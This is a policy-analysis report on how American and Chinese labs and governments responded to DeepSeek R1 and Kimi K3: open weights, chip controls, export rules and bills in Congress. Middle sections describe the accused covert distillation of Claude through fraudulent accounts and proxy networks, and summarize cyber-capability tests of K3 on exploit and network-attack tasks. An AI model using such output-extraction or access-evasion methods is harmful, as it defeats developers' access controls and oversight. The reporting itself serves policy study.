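Hugging Face can already tell users apart well enough to remove repeat downloads, and if it also knows roughly where they are, it could publish download totals by users' country. Companies could report how much of their work depends on foreign models and how long it would take to replace them. The House committees estimated that replacement would take months in some cases, but an average across many companies would better measure how much a break in relations would disrupt them.

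Researchers would also have to separate the effect of a model's popularity from that of its capability. Small Qwen models are popular but far from the frontier, while the large Kimi models are much closer to it but have far fewer downloads (11.7 million for K2.5 by May 2026). American developers should publish more small, convenient models if they respond mainly to Qwen's popularity, and train stronger frontier models sooner if they respond mainly to Kimi's capability. Meta has released both a 30-billion-parameter model, Muse-Glimmer, and the much larger Muse Spark Open, so its releases don't show which effect is stronger.

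## How laboratories and governments responded to DeepSeek R1

R1's popularity is also hard to separate from its capability. DeepSeek's app topped Apple's download chart within a week of the model's release in January 2025. Over the next year and a half, several American and Chinese companies changed how openly they published their models, and both governments changed policies that affect the race. R1 prompted some of these changes, but others were already under way.

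### What DeepSeek published

R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. OpenAI had offered one, o1, since September 2024, but had not explained in detail how it trained the model. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1's weights under the MIT License, together with a chatbot, an API and a paper on its methods. DeepSeek also allowed anyone to train other models on R1's answers.

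The paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes a simple form of reinforcement learning, or training by reward. DeepSeek began with V3, a general model it had published in December, and set it problems whose answers a program could check. The model attempted each problem 16 times. Training then made an attempt more or less likely according to its advantage,

*A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation

where *r* is the attempt's reward and the other two terms describe the rewards of all 16 attempts. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If four attempts are correct, each of them has an advantage of 1.73. If 12 are correct, each has an advantage of only 0.58, so the model learns most from successes on problems it usually gets wrong.

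This training raised an early version's score on a difficult mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. That version's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added worked examples and more training to produce R1. DeepSeek then used 800,000 examples to train six smaller models of 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters.

Other laboratories could therefore learn from R1's paper and answers as well as from its weights.

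### Capability, cost and openness

*DeepSeek-R1* reports scores for R1 that are close to o1's on many tests and far above V3's on problems that need several steps of reasoning. The o1 scores come from OpenAI, because DeepSeek had trouble reaching o1's API from China.

| Test | V3 | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 36.2 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
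| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1's price surprised people as much as its benchmark scores. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. DeepSeek had put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million. In a later version of the R1 paper, it put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, based on 147,000 hours of chip time at $2 an hour. Neither figure includes salaries or earlier experiments, so they don't show what it would cost a new company to do the same.

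On Monday 27 January, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, which Meinhardt and colleagues describe as the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history. The Standard's *Sam Altman Praises DeepSeek R1 and Promises More From OpenAI* attributes the fall to the popularity of DeepSeek's chatbot, which seemed to undermine the assumption that better AI needs ever more computing power. Investors worried that AI companies would buy fewer chips. If they had expected R1 to set off a spending race, Nvidia's shares should have risen.

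The political reaction to R1 focused on rivalry. Marc Andreessen, an American venture capitalist, called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" two days after praising its openness as a gift to the world. According to Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025), President Trump called R1 a "positive development" and "a wakeup call for our industries."

Some people in the industry were less surprised. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that month that V3 had been the real innovation and should have attracted attention in December. He thought DeepSeek's costs were roughly in line with the usual fall in the price of training, and that the novelty was a Chinese company getting there first.

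### OpenAI moves releases forward and publishes a model

On the night of the market fall, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called R1 impressive and promised "much better models," adding that "we will pull up some releases," as quoted in The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*. His statement is unusually direct evidence of a laboratory speeding up because of a rival.

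But Altman did not name the releases. OpenAI released its next reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January, and Altman had already announced on 17 January, before R1 came out, that it would ship in about two weeks. A company can also bring forward the launch of a finished model without developing models any faster.

A company can also launch sooner by testing less. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave some testers from months to days, and the newspaper's sources blamed competition. OpenAI already had several strong American rivals, so the report is weak evidence that R1 in particular made the company less careful.

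R1 had a clearer effect on secrecy. OpenAI had hidden most of o1's reasoning from users, while DeepSeek's chatbot displayed R1's. In a Reddit question-and-answer session on 31 January, Altman said that OpenAI would show more and credited R1 with changing the company's mind. OpenAI began doing so for o3-mini a week later. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) reports that he also said there that the company needed a different open-source strategy. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that changing the strategy was not their highest priority.

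Two months after R1's release, OpenAI announced that it would publish a model's weights. Insiders told Fortune (2025) that DeepSeek was only part of the reason. Businesses wanted models they could inspect and adapt, and OpenAI's shrinking lead made it harder to justify keeping everything closed.

OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss, in two sizes on 5 August 2025. *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) reports that the larger one, with 117 billion parameters, performs close to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller closed models. Two days later, OpenAI released the more capable GPT-5 but kept its weights private.

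OpenAI had postponed gpt-oss in July for more safety tests. It fine-tuned the larger model on biology and hacking data, as an attacker might, to see how dangerous it could become. Even with OpenAI's own training tools, these versions stayed below the level that the company classes as high capability. Three outside groups reviewed the method. The episode suggests that competition doesn't always reduce testing, although much of this work dealt with a risk that OpenAI could have avoided by keeping the model closed.

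OpenAI presented its own open-weight release as part of a contest between countries. *Open weights and AI for all* (OpenAI, 2025) describes models as "a form of soft power" and argues that the country whose models are most widely adopted will shape global standards. OpenAI hopes open weights will persuade undecided countries to build on American technology. The announcement does not mention DeepSeek, but it quotes OpenAI's March submission to the White House, which cited DeepSeek as a sign that the American lead was narrowing.

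### Meta turns the other way

Meta at first took R1 as support for its own practice of releasing open weights. On Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2025), two days after the market fall, Mark Zuckerberg predicted a global open-source standard and said "it's important that it's an American standard." He also hoped to use some of DeepSeek's advances in Meta's systems. Meta was then the best-known American publisher of open weights, so R1 competed with it on both openness and capability.

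By July Zuckerberg was more cautious. Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* predicts that AI more capable than people will create new safety problems and says the company must be "careful about what we choose to open source." In December Bloomberg's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) reported that the next model, codenamed Avocado, might be closed. Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 without its weights, though Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would also include open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). By August he was arguing for open source again.

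R1 may have contributed to this turn. Newsio (2025), reposting a CNBC report, describes people at Meta who were upset that R1 had used parts of Llama's architecture and saw this as a risk of publishing models. But Meta had also described Llama's architecture in research papers, so a rival could have copied it without the weights.

Meta had other reasons for moving to a closed model. The Decoder's *Meta is reportedly ditching open Llama models for Avocado, a closed model* reports that the open approach lost support inside the company after Llama 4 performed poorly in 2025, and that a closed model would let Meta sell access. Meanwhile, Meta was training Avocado with help from several outside models, including one from Google.

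Meta's move away from open weights fits poorly with the theory that companies release their models openly when they are behind and close them when they lead. Llama 4's failure left Meta further behind, which should have made openness more attractive. Instead, its managers concluded that open releases were helping competitors and earning Meta too little in return.

### Chinese companies start publishing

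More Chinese companies began releasing open models after R1. According to Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* (2026), the industry had relied mainly on closed models, and most companies did not publish theirs by default. In 2025 ByteDance and Tencent published eight to nine times as many models as the year before, and Baidu went from none on Hugging Face to more than 100. Hugging Face usually lists each size or version of a model separately, so Baidu did not necessarily train 100 different models.

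Baidu's shift to open models is the easiest to connect with R1. The company had long defended closed models, but less than a month after R1's release it announced that it would open its next Ernie series. Hugging Face attributes the wider shift partly to confidence, because R1 showed that a company with limited computing power could make rapid progress.

Chinese companies were releasing open models before R1. Alibaba had been publishing Qwen well before then, and Z.ai had published earlier GLM models. The chip shortage gave other companies the same reason as DeepSeek to let outsiders host their models. Hugging Face describes the companies as responding to common limits on chips and money without agreeing to coordinate. Without R1, some of them would probably still have opened their models later, but fewer would have done so, and less suddenly.

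The shift also brought Moonshot closer to the frontier. The company had mostly kept its models closed until July 2025, when it published Kimi K2, with an architecture closely based on that of DeepSeek's V3. DeepSeek's openness therefore gave Moonshot a design and made publication look worthwhile. Moonshot still had to train K2 itself, and it might have done well with another design.

Some of the newcomers were American startups. Deep Cogito fine-tuned DeepSeek's V3 to make a model that Hugging Face described as the leading American open-weight model in November 2025. Reflection AI raised $2 billion that October and presented itself as a Western answer to DeepSeek, according to State of AI's *Open Models Are Now Geopolitics*. The money alone does not put Reflection at the frontier, but its investors were paying for a response to a Chinese open model, which is better evidence of a more intense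 race than a general rise in AI spending.

### Washington backs open models

On 23 July 2025 the Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan*, its plan to win the AI race. The section on encouraging open-source and open-weight AI calls for "leading open models founded on American values". FedScoop reports that the administration expects such models to have "geostrategic value" because businesses and researchers worldwide might adopt them as standards.

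Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) describes the plan's support for open-sourcing as unexpected, because some officials worried that China was benefiting from knowledge that Americans shared. R1 strengthened both sides of that argument. Critics could point out that Chinese laboratories had learned from Llama, while supporters could reply that the world would build on Chinese models if American companies stopped publishing.

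The administration sided with supporters of open-weight models. This didn't reverse a ban, since the Biden administration's Commerce Department had recommended in July 2024 that the government monitor these models without restricting them. The new argument was that their spread abroad would serve national power. DeepSeek's success could explain that change in reasoning, but the timing alone can't show that R1 caused it.

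The plan mostly encouraged companies to publish their models and left the decision to them. This tended to reduce secrecy and gave the United States another way to compete with China. If the plan led companies to publish strong models they would otherwise have kept closed, it also helped developers abroad that were behind, including Chinese ones.

### Chip rules tighten and loosen

American controls on chip exports moved in both directions after R1.

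| Date | Change | Effect on exports |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025, a week before R1 | The Biden administration announces limits on AI chip exports to most countries | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence to sell China the H20, a chip it designed to comply with earlier rules | Tighter |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration drops the January limits before they take effect | Looser |
| July 2025 | It promises licences for the H20 | Looser |
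| December 2025 | Trump agrees to let approved Chinese customers buy the more powerful H200 | Looser |
| January 2026 | The Commerce Department begins judging H200 applications case by case instead of presuming refusal | Looser |

The H20 restriction is the policy most likely to have been a response to R1. In late January 2025 the leaders of the House's China committee cited DeepSeek when they asked the White House to consider restricting the chip. Reasoning models need a lot of computing power to write out their working, and the H20 is well suited to that task. But when the government restricted the chip in April, it cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and officials had discussed a restriction before R1.

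R1 was used to argue both for and against US export controls on chips. Those who wanted tighter controls pointed to how much China could do with the chips it had. Others concluded that the controls had failed, and that the United States might as well sell chips to China and keep its developers dependent on American technology. R1 was weak evidence of failure and could not show how well the later rules worked, because DeepSeek trained it on 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips, which Chinese companies could buy legally until the rules were tightened in late 2023.

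The loosening of chip export rules in July and December is harder to connect with R1. It came during trade negotiations with China, and Nvidia had lobbied for it. If fear of DeepSeek had determined policy, the rules should have kept tightening as Chinese models improved.

### China keeps its experts at home

The Chinese government celebrated DeepSeek but also became more protective of the company's staff. The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of February 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. The authorities feared that travellers might reveal confidential information or that the US government might detain them. In March, The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could no longer travel abroad freely and that DeepSeek's parent company was holding their passports.

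Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and neither showed how many people the limits affected. If they were accurate, China became more secretive about its experts while its companies published more weights. The two policies are compatible because a downloaded model does not include its developers' knowledge of what to try next, which is the main advantage a company still has to protect after giving away its finished models.

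### How far each response can be traced to R1

The next table grades how well each response can be attributed to R1. The link is strong if the decision-makers credited R1 and acted soon after its release. It is moderate if they or others involved pointed to DeepSeek but also had other reasons, and weak if the evidence is mainly timing.

| Response | Measure of racing | Link to R1 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI shows more of its models' reasoning | Less secrecy | Strong |
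| OpenAI promises earlier releases | Faster pace | Strong for the promise, weak for any particular release |
| OpenAI cuts testing time | Less safety effort | Weak |
| OpenAI publishes gpt-oss | Less secrecy, with added safety tests | Moderate |
| Meta keeps Muse Spark closed | More secrecy | Weak |
| Baidu and other Chinese companies publish weights | Less secrecy and more contenders | Moderate |
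| Investors fund Reflection AI | More spending and possibly another contender | Moderate |
| The White House supports open models | Less secrecy | Weak |
| The United States restricts the H20 | Slower pace in China, if it works | Moderate |
| The United States loosens chip controls | Faster pace in China | Weak |
| China limits travel by AI staff | More secrecy | Moderate for DeepSeek's staff, weak for others |
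| OpenAI and its partners announce Stargate | More spending | None |

In *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), published on 21 January, one day after R1's release, OpenAI promised to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. The timing misleadingly makes the investment look like an immediate reaction to China.

Preparations for Stargate began well before its launch. heise online's *AI monster project Stargate is already under construction* notes that speculation about the project began in March 2024. Builders started work on the first site, in Texas, that June, according to TechRepublic's *Stargate’s First AI Data Center in Texas*. At the launch, Larry Ellison of Oracle said ten buildings were already under construction, ENR reports.

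Similarly, Meta announced in the week of R1's release, before the stock market reacted, that it planned to spend $60 billion to $65 billion in 2025. On the earnings call five days later, Zuckerberg said it was too early to judge what DeepSeek meant for spending, and he left the plan unchanged. R1 might still have affected whether companies later expanded or cut such projects, but the original announcements are not evidence that it did.

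### Whether a closed R1 would have caused the same alarm

The timing suggests that much of the alarm did not depend on the release of the weights. Anyone could download R1 from 20 January, but the market did not fall until 27 January, after the app had reached the top of the App Store. DeepSeek could have offered the same app at the same low price without releasing the weights.

DeepSeek's earlier releases also show that openness alone was not enough to provoke a strong reaction. V3, released less than four weeks before R1, had open weights, a low price and a published training cost, but investors mostly did not worry about cheap training in December. Meinhardt and colleagues note that attentive analysts were already following DeepSeek, but that the wider American debate did not see its success coming.

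Determining whether openness was necessary for the response to R1, however, requires comparing R1 with closed models, because V3 was also open. In November 2024, DeepSeek had offered a preview of its reasoning model through its chatbot without releasing the weights. On the same day as R1's release, Moonshot announced Kimi k1.5, a closed model that it said matched o1 in mathematics and programming.

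| | Open weights | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| **Weaker than o1** | V3: little alarm | DeepSeek's November preview: little alarm |
| **Reported to be close to o1** | R1: great alarm | Kimi k1.5: little alarm |

R1 drew more attention than Moonshot's Kimi k1.5, which is the best evidence that openness mattered. Moonshot also published a paper on its methods, so the difference can't be due to R1's paper alone. Outsiders could test R1 on their own machines within hours, but they had to take more of Moonshot's results on trust.

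But the two releases differed in more than their weights, so comparing them can't establish how much openness contributed. Moonshot's chatbot was little known outside China and lacked R1's combination of a free English-language app and a very cheap API. DeepSeek had also gained a following among engineers with V3. If Moonshot's app had reached the top of the American App Store that weekend, k1.5 might have caused a similar panic even without open weights.

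Open weights made R1's low price more believable. A company can sell a closed model below cost to win customers, and outsiders may not be able to tell. Microsoft and others were hosting R1 on their own chips within days, so they could measure what it cost to run, but they could not check what it had cost to train, which was the figure that worried Nvidia's investors most.

How much R1's open weights mattered also depends on which response is considered. Altman promised better models and earlier releases because R1 was a strong competitor, which it would also have been with closed weights. A closed R1 could also have led OpenAI to show more of its models' reasoning, since DeepSeek could have displayed R1's reasoning in a closed chatbot. American officials worried about the narrowing gap with China would have had nearly as much reason to worry if R1 had been closed.

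The evidence from 2025 suggests that R1's capability mainly explains the pressure to move faster, while its openness better explains why other companies began to publish their models. If R1 had been closed, Baidu could not have learned from it that giving a model away brings worldwide attention, and Zuckerberg would have had less reason to call for an American open standard. The newly published models then gave laggards more to build on, which could add to the pressure later even if R1's openness did not at first.

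## How laboratories and governments responded to Kimi K3

The next Chinese model to alarm Washington was Kimi K3, built by Moonshot, one of the companies that turned to open weights after R1. Moonshot unveiled it on 17 July 2026 (16 July in the United States) and published the weights on 27 July. American laboratories had responded to R1 by promising better models. This time American officials also threatened to punish Moonshot and restrict K3, and more than 270 companies and organisations signed a letter against restricting open weights.

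### How strong K3 was and who could run it

K3 entered a ranking of how well models program websites at the top, according to Ji and Pedone in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz called it very good but put it at least four months behind the best closed models, and his best guess was six. He also suspected that it did better on benchmarks than in practical work.

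Few organisations could run K3 themselves. Its network contains 896 parts called experts. Only 16 of them process any one token, which reduces the computation needed, but the host has to hold all 896 in memory. The download is 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, and the blogger Gupta gives the recommended hardware as at least 64 accelerators, or specialised AI chips. If each chip cost $30,000, 64 of them would cost about $1.9 million before networking and electricity. A hospital would probably rent access instead, while a cloud company or a government could afford to run its own copy. Laboratories building rival models also got a detailed technical report, according to Lv (2026) in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*.

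On 23 July the British and American testing institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test had 41 tasks in which a model tries to turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser's V8 engine into a working attack. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking. K3 never ran its own code on the target, whereas the best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

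For an ordinary attacker, the gap was probably smaller than these scores suggest. AISI and CAISI tested the American models with safeguards switched off, but customers get them with safeguards on. K3's safeguards, by contrast, had not blocked such attacks.

The institutes published these results four days before the weights came out. Having the weights would have helped their testing a little, because the way Moonshot hosted K3 meant they could run only some of their tests.

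### The accusation that Moonshot copied Claude

On 22 July WDEZ's *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, had accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable. He also claimed that Moonshot had broken export controls by using Nvidia chips, according to the commentary *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026). Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" for distillation that amounts to theft.

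According to Axios, the administration accepted small-scale or authorised distillation but treated distillation as theft when companies collected outputs in bulk through fraudulent accounts or by evading access rules.

Before K3's release, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* had accused Moonshot of targeting Claude's coding, reasoning and other skills in more than 3.4 million exchanges. In April the State Department ordered a worldwide campaign to draw attention to distillation attacks. The same month, according to the trade magazine Security Management, Kratsios wrote that the White House planned to share information about distillation attempts with American AI companies.

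On 27 July, China's Ministry of Commerce called the charge baseless and promised to take "all measures necessary" to defend Chinese interests (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). The ministry pointed to the very short interval between American and Chinese releases, presumably because it leaves little time for copying. It also said that many American companies distil Chinese models. Nvidia at least does, but DeepSeek and others allow distillation, whereas Kratsios accused Moonshot of taking outputs covertly.

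Most outside observers thought distillation had helped Moonshot but only partly explained K3's performance. Mowshowitz called K3 "somewhat distilled." OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from OpenAI's. The scale of Anthropic's earlier accusation, 3.4 million exchanges, also suggests that distillation played a limited but useful role. At 2,000 tokens per exchange, Moonshot would have collected about 7 billion tokens, far fewer than the trillions used to pretrain a large model. But DeepSeek needed only 800,000 examples to train its small reasoning models, so 3.4 million could make a real difference in the later stages of training.

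People interpret the size of the gap between K3 and the American models in opposite ways, so it cannot settle the question. Chan argues that such a narrow gap makes it hard to believe Chinese laboratories keep up through distillation alone. Amodei thinks distillation can bring them to within a few months of the frontier, which is about where Mowshowitz placed K3. Moonshot's training data would be much better evidence, but an open-weight release does not include it.

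How much K3 owes to distillation affects how a leader should respond. Suppose a follower can copy any closed model in four months. If the leader develops models faster, the follower copies better ones and is still four months behind, so the leader gains more by stopping the copying than by speeding up. American officials who believed the distillation accusation therefore had a reason to favor barriers against copying over faster development. If K3 owes most of its ability to Moonshot's own engineers, blocking distillation would gain the leader little.

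### The push for a ban and the letter against it

According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, reports emerged around 20 July that the administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models. The German broadcaster DW reported that Trump was threatening to block American access.

Officials had previously considered putting more Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, which Axios says would effectively cut off American access to their models without a licence. Z.ai's case casts doubt on this. Axios found that its open-weight model was among the five most used on the American marketplace OpenRouter in the week of K3's launch, even though Z.ai was already on the list. Being listed makes it harder for a company to buy American technology, but people who have already downloaded its weights still have them.

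Twenty-five companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) on 24 July. It concedes that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' models. It asks the government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to provide computing power for startups and researchers. It also defends distillation as a common technique and asks for targeted action against unlawful copying.

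Tom's Hardware noted that none of the first 25 signatories sold a closed frontier model. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, but Anthropic did not. Most of those involved stood to gain from the position they took.

| Who | Position | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD | Against restrictions | They sell chips to companies that run open models |
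| Microsoft and Together AI | Against restrictions | They earn money by hosting models |
| DoorDash | Against restrictions | It uses Chinese models |
| Meta and Mistral | Against restrictions | They publish weights themselves |
| OpenAI and Google | Against restrictions | They publish some weights, but lose sales to free models |
| Anthropic | Against a ban, for other controls | It publishes no weights and competes with Chinese developers |
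| Trump administration | For open weights, against covert distillation | It wants American models to lead without hurting American users |
| Chinese government | Against sanctions | It wants foreigners to adopt Chinese models |

OpenAI's support for the letter is the most surprising. Brockman told reporters on 23 July that "having more models is a good thing," though Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) noted that he did not directly oppose a ban. OpenAI had little to lose by signing, since the letter included no demands on closed developers, and broad restrictions on open weights could have affected its own gpt-oss.

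Another OpenAI employee, Dean Ball, was blunter about the commercial problem. In a post quoted in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, he called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist," meaning that they slow AI development. Interconnects connects the remark to the economics of building data centres. Ball's remark fits the argument that free models reduce the profit from racing, and he works at a company that would lose that profit. But Interconnects also points out that many commentators have an incentive to play down the best open models.

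*Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* argues that a ban would also put American researchers at a disadvantage while everyone else kept using the models, and would do nothing about attackers abroad. Most of the dispute took place before 27 July, while K3 was still closed, though everyone knew that the weights were coming. If K3 had been available only as a hosted service, it would have been easier to keep out, because the government could have blocked the service instead of trying to control copies.

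### Amodei's position

Anthropic's absence from the letter led some people to accuse it of wanting a ban to protect its sales. Amodei replied on 27 July, in a statement published by Anthropic, that the company had never advocated a ban. He described open-weight models without dangerous capabilities as a public good.

Amodei most fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. He considers it irrelevant to this threat whether the models are open. The most dangerous model might be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to China's armed forces and security services, so publishing K3 could not have reassured him about that.

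He also worries about cyberattacks, biological attacks and models that do not act as their developers intend. Openness matters for these risks because developers cannot monitor or withdraw published weights. But he argues that banning American businesses from using the weights would not stop criminals from using them.

Instead he supports three measures:

- **Chip controls.** The United States should stop selling China powerful chips and the equipment to make them, and crack down on smuggling.
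- **Action against large-scale distillation.** Amodei thinks distillation lets Chinese developers partly make up for their lack of chips.
- **Mandatory safety tests.** These would cover every sufficiently capable model before release, whether open or closed, and exempt weaker ones.

Amodei agrees with the letter that open weights strengthen competition and give customers more control. He disagrees that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. His example is biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone weaponise a virus, while developing and distributing a defence could take years. He favours testing models to find out which side they help. This is better than assuming an answer, though testing a model's abilities cannot show how fast defenders will use it.

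The charge of self-interest has some merit even though Amodei rejected a ban. Chip controls and action on distillation would weaken Anthropic's Chinese competitors, including those that keep their models closed. But mandatory testing would also apply to Anthropic, and a company seeking only protection from cheap rivals would have had more to gain from a ban.

### Bills in Congress

Congress had started work on both distillation and open models before K3. The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, introduced in the House on 15 April, targets foreign adversaries that extract key features of closed American models. A bipartisan Senate bill with the same aim followed on 5 August and went to the banking committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5252 (119th) Legislative Design*. K3 may have helped to produce the Senate bill, but not the House bill, which was introduced before K3's release.

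The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which deals with adoption, also predates K3, since Chilson (2026) cited a June draft of it in written testimony to Congress. It passed an Energy and Commerce subcommittee on 1 September (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026). The bill would direct the Commerce Department to find and remove obstacles to the use of American open models. The department would also assess the risks of models from foreign adversaries, including censorship, weak safeguards and threats to personal data. It would publish comparisons of these models with American ones on cost, performance and adoption.

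As Evans describes it, the bill would not ban Chinese models. Its comparisons might even help those models if the department found them cheaper and just as good.

### What the House report recommends

The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) announced on 31 July, four days after Moonshot published K3's weights, that two committee chairmen would continue the inquiry into Chinese models they had opened in April. Their report, published on 20 November, describes cases of American companies using the models and makes two broad claims about how China caught up and why its companies give models away.

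The first claim is that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. The House Homeland Security Committee cites federal investigations that found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest outputs from those models. These findings are evidence that extraction took place, but they do not show how much it contributed to China's progress. The committee's report also finds that American companies help supply the data that trains Chinese models, so theft by Chinese developers is not the whole explanation.

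To support the second claim, that Beijing promotes open weights to create dependence, the chairmen cite the call by China's State Council for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence," and the state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing that help developers survive heavy losses. They think the profitable stage has begun, because new licences, including K3's, require some large users to negotiate separate agreements. The State Council's order is good evidence of what the government wants, but weaker evidence of why a company publishes a particular model. Moonshot's chip shortage could also explain its openness, and a startup that needs money would be expected to charge a licence fee.

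In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, Smalley (2026) counts 12 recommendations. They fall into several groups:

- **An American alternative.** The government should back a national effort to build open-weight models. In a separate appeal to Trump, the chairmen also asked for developers to get access to federal computing and for agencies to use their models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.
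- **Disclosure.** Companies should be able to establish where a model came from and provide an "AI bill of materials," a list of the AI components in a product.
- **Limits on use.** Contractors should not use Chinese models in federal work, and operators should keep them out of sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.
- **Testing and enforcement.** The government should evaluate Chinese models systematically, share information about threats and impose costs on illicit extraction.

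These recommendations are narrower than a national ban. Airbnb could presumably keep using Qwen to answer customers, but a company that also wanted federal contracts might drop the model to avoid maintaining two systems. A disclosure requirement could have a similar effect. Two days before the report, Reuters wrote that the administration was considering a rule that would make companies reveal their use of Chinese models. The administration hoped the rule would discourage that use without new restrictions that might anger the industry or Beijing.

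The chairmen published their appeal hours after Trump returned from a warm meeting with Xi in Shenzhen. American policy was divided between Congress, which was preparing for a contest over whose models people use, and the president, who was trying to improve relations with China.

### Laboratories and other countries

American laboratories competed with K3 by cutting prices and publishing models, though OpenAI may have had other reasons for its price cuts. The American startup Thinking Machines released its first open-weight model in the same week that Moonshot unveiled K3, so it must have started work on the model earlier. Meta released Muse Spark Open in October, but it had already promised open models in April. Muse Spark Open gave American companies a large domestic alternative, which the House report says the market lacked at a competitive price and performance.

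Moonshot said it had reduced the hacking skills of K3's successor, K3.1 Pro. It may have done so because of criticism of K3, or because China's October draft rules included a ban on exporting malicious-software systems.

*Kimi K3 under fire, part 2* (Li, 2026) reports that Chinese officials and state media treated the accusations against Moonshot as part of an American effort to contain China's open-weight AI. The US government saw its threats as a defence against theft, but the Chinese government took them as evidence of hostility, which is an example of the security dilemma.

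Countries without frontier developers have less reason to exclude Chinese models. Singapore had already adapted Qwen to regional languages and would have kept its copy under an American ban. Britain, which has a strong testing institute, helped to evaluate K3. Foreign companies also signed the American letter, including SAP and Siemens from Germany, Nokia from Finland, Sakana AI from Japan and Lenovo from China. Although the letter was about American leadership, they presumably signed it to keep their choice of models.

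### What changed on each measure of racing

The next table sorts the responses by the four measures of a race. The last column gives a judgement on whether each response would still have been likely if Moonshot had kept K3 closed.

| Measure | Response | Likely with a closed K3? |
|---|---|---|
| Pace and spending | OpenAI cuts its prices, which leaves less revenue for development | Yes, if K3 had been as cheap |
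| Pace and spending | House chairmen ask for federal computing for open models | No |
| Safety effort | AISI and CAISI test K3 | Yes, since they tested it before the weights were out |
| Safety effort | Moonshot reduces K3.1 Pro's hacking skills | Less likely, since a host can block misuse later |
| Secrecy | Officials threaten sanctions over distillation | Yes |
| Secrecy | The administration considers a disclosure rule | Less likely, since hosted use is easier to trace |
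| Contenders | Officials discuss a ban on Chinese models | Partly |
| Contenders | Congress advances a bill to promote American open models | No, but the bill predates K3 |

The distillation dispute could make closed laboratories more secretive. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and such reasoning is especially useful for training. A laboratory that fears this will want to show users less of its model's reasoning. After R1, by contrast, competition led OpenAI to show more. The accusation does not depend on K3's openness, so here a rival's capability increased secrecy even though its open weights reduced it.

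### How the reaction differed from 2025

The American reaction shifted towards exclusion, but less than the talk of a ban suggests. In 2025 the main restriction was on chips going to China. In 2026 officials also wanted to stop Chinese developers from collecting the outputs of American models and to discourage American companies from using Chinese weights. Much of this had begun by April, so K3 intensified a campaign that was already under way. By late November the administration was leaning towards disclosure, and the House report's first group of recommendations was about building an American alternative.

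The United States still led at the frontier, and its companies had promised after R1 to stay ahead. But it trailed China in open-weight models, so Congress now wanted American developers to catch up there. That race is for users and need not advance the frontier, though an American model strong enough to replace K3 would give developers everywhere another starting point close to the frontier.

There is no clear sign that K3 led a laboratory to cut its safety work. The governments' tests and Moonshot's changes to K3.1 Pro added safety work, and Anthropic later delayed its next training run, though it did not attribute the delay to K3. But outsiders would probably not learn if a company had shortened an internal test. As of November, most of the new spending was still only a proposal.

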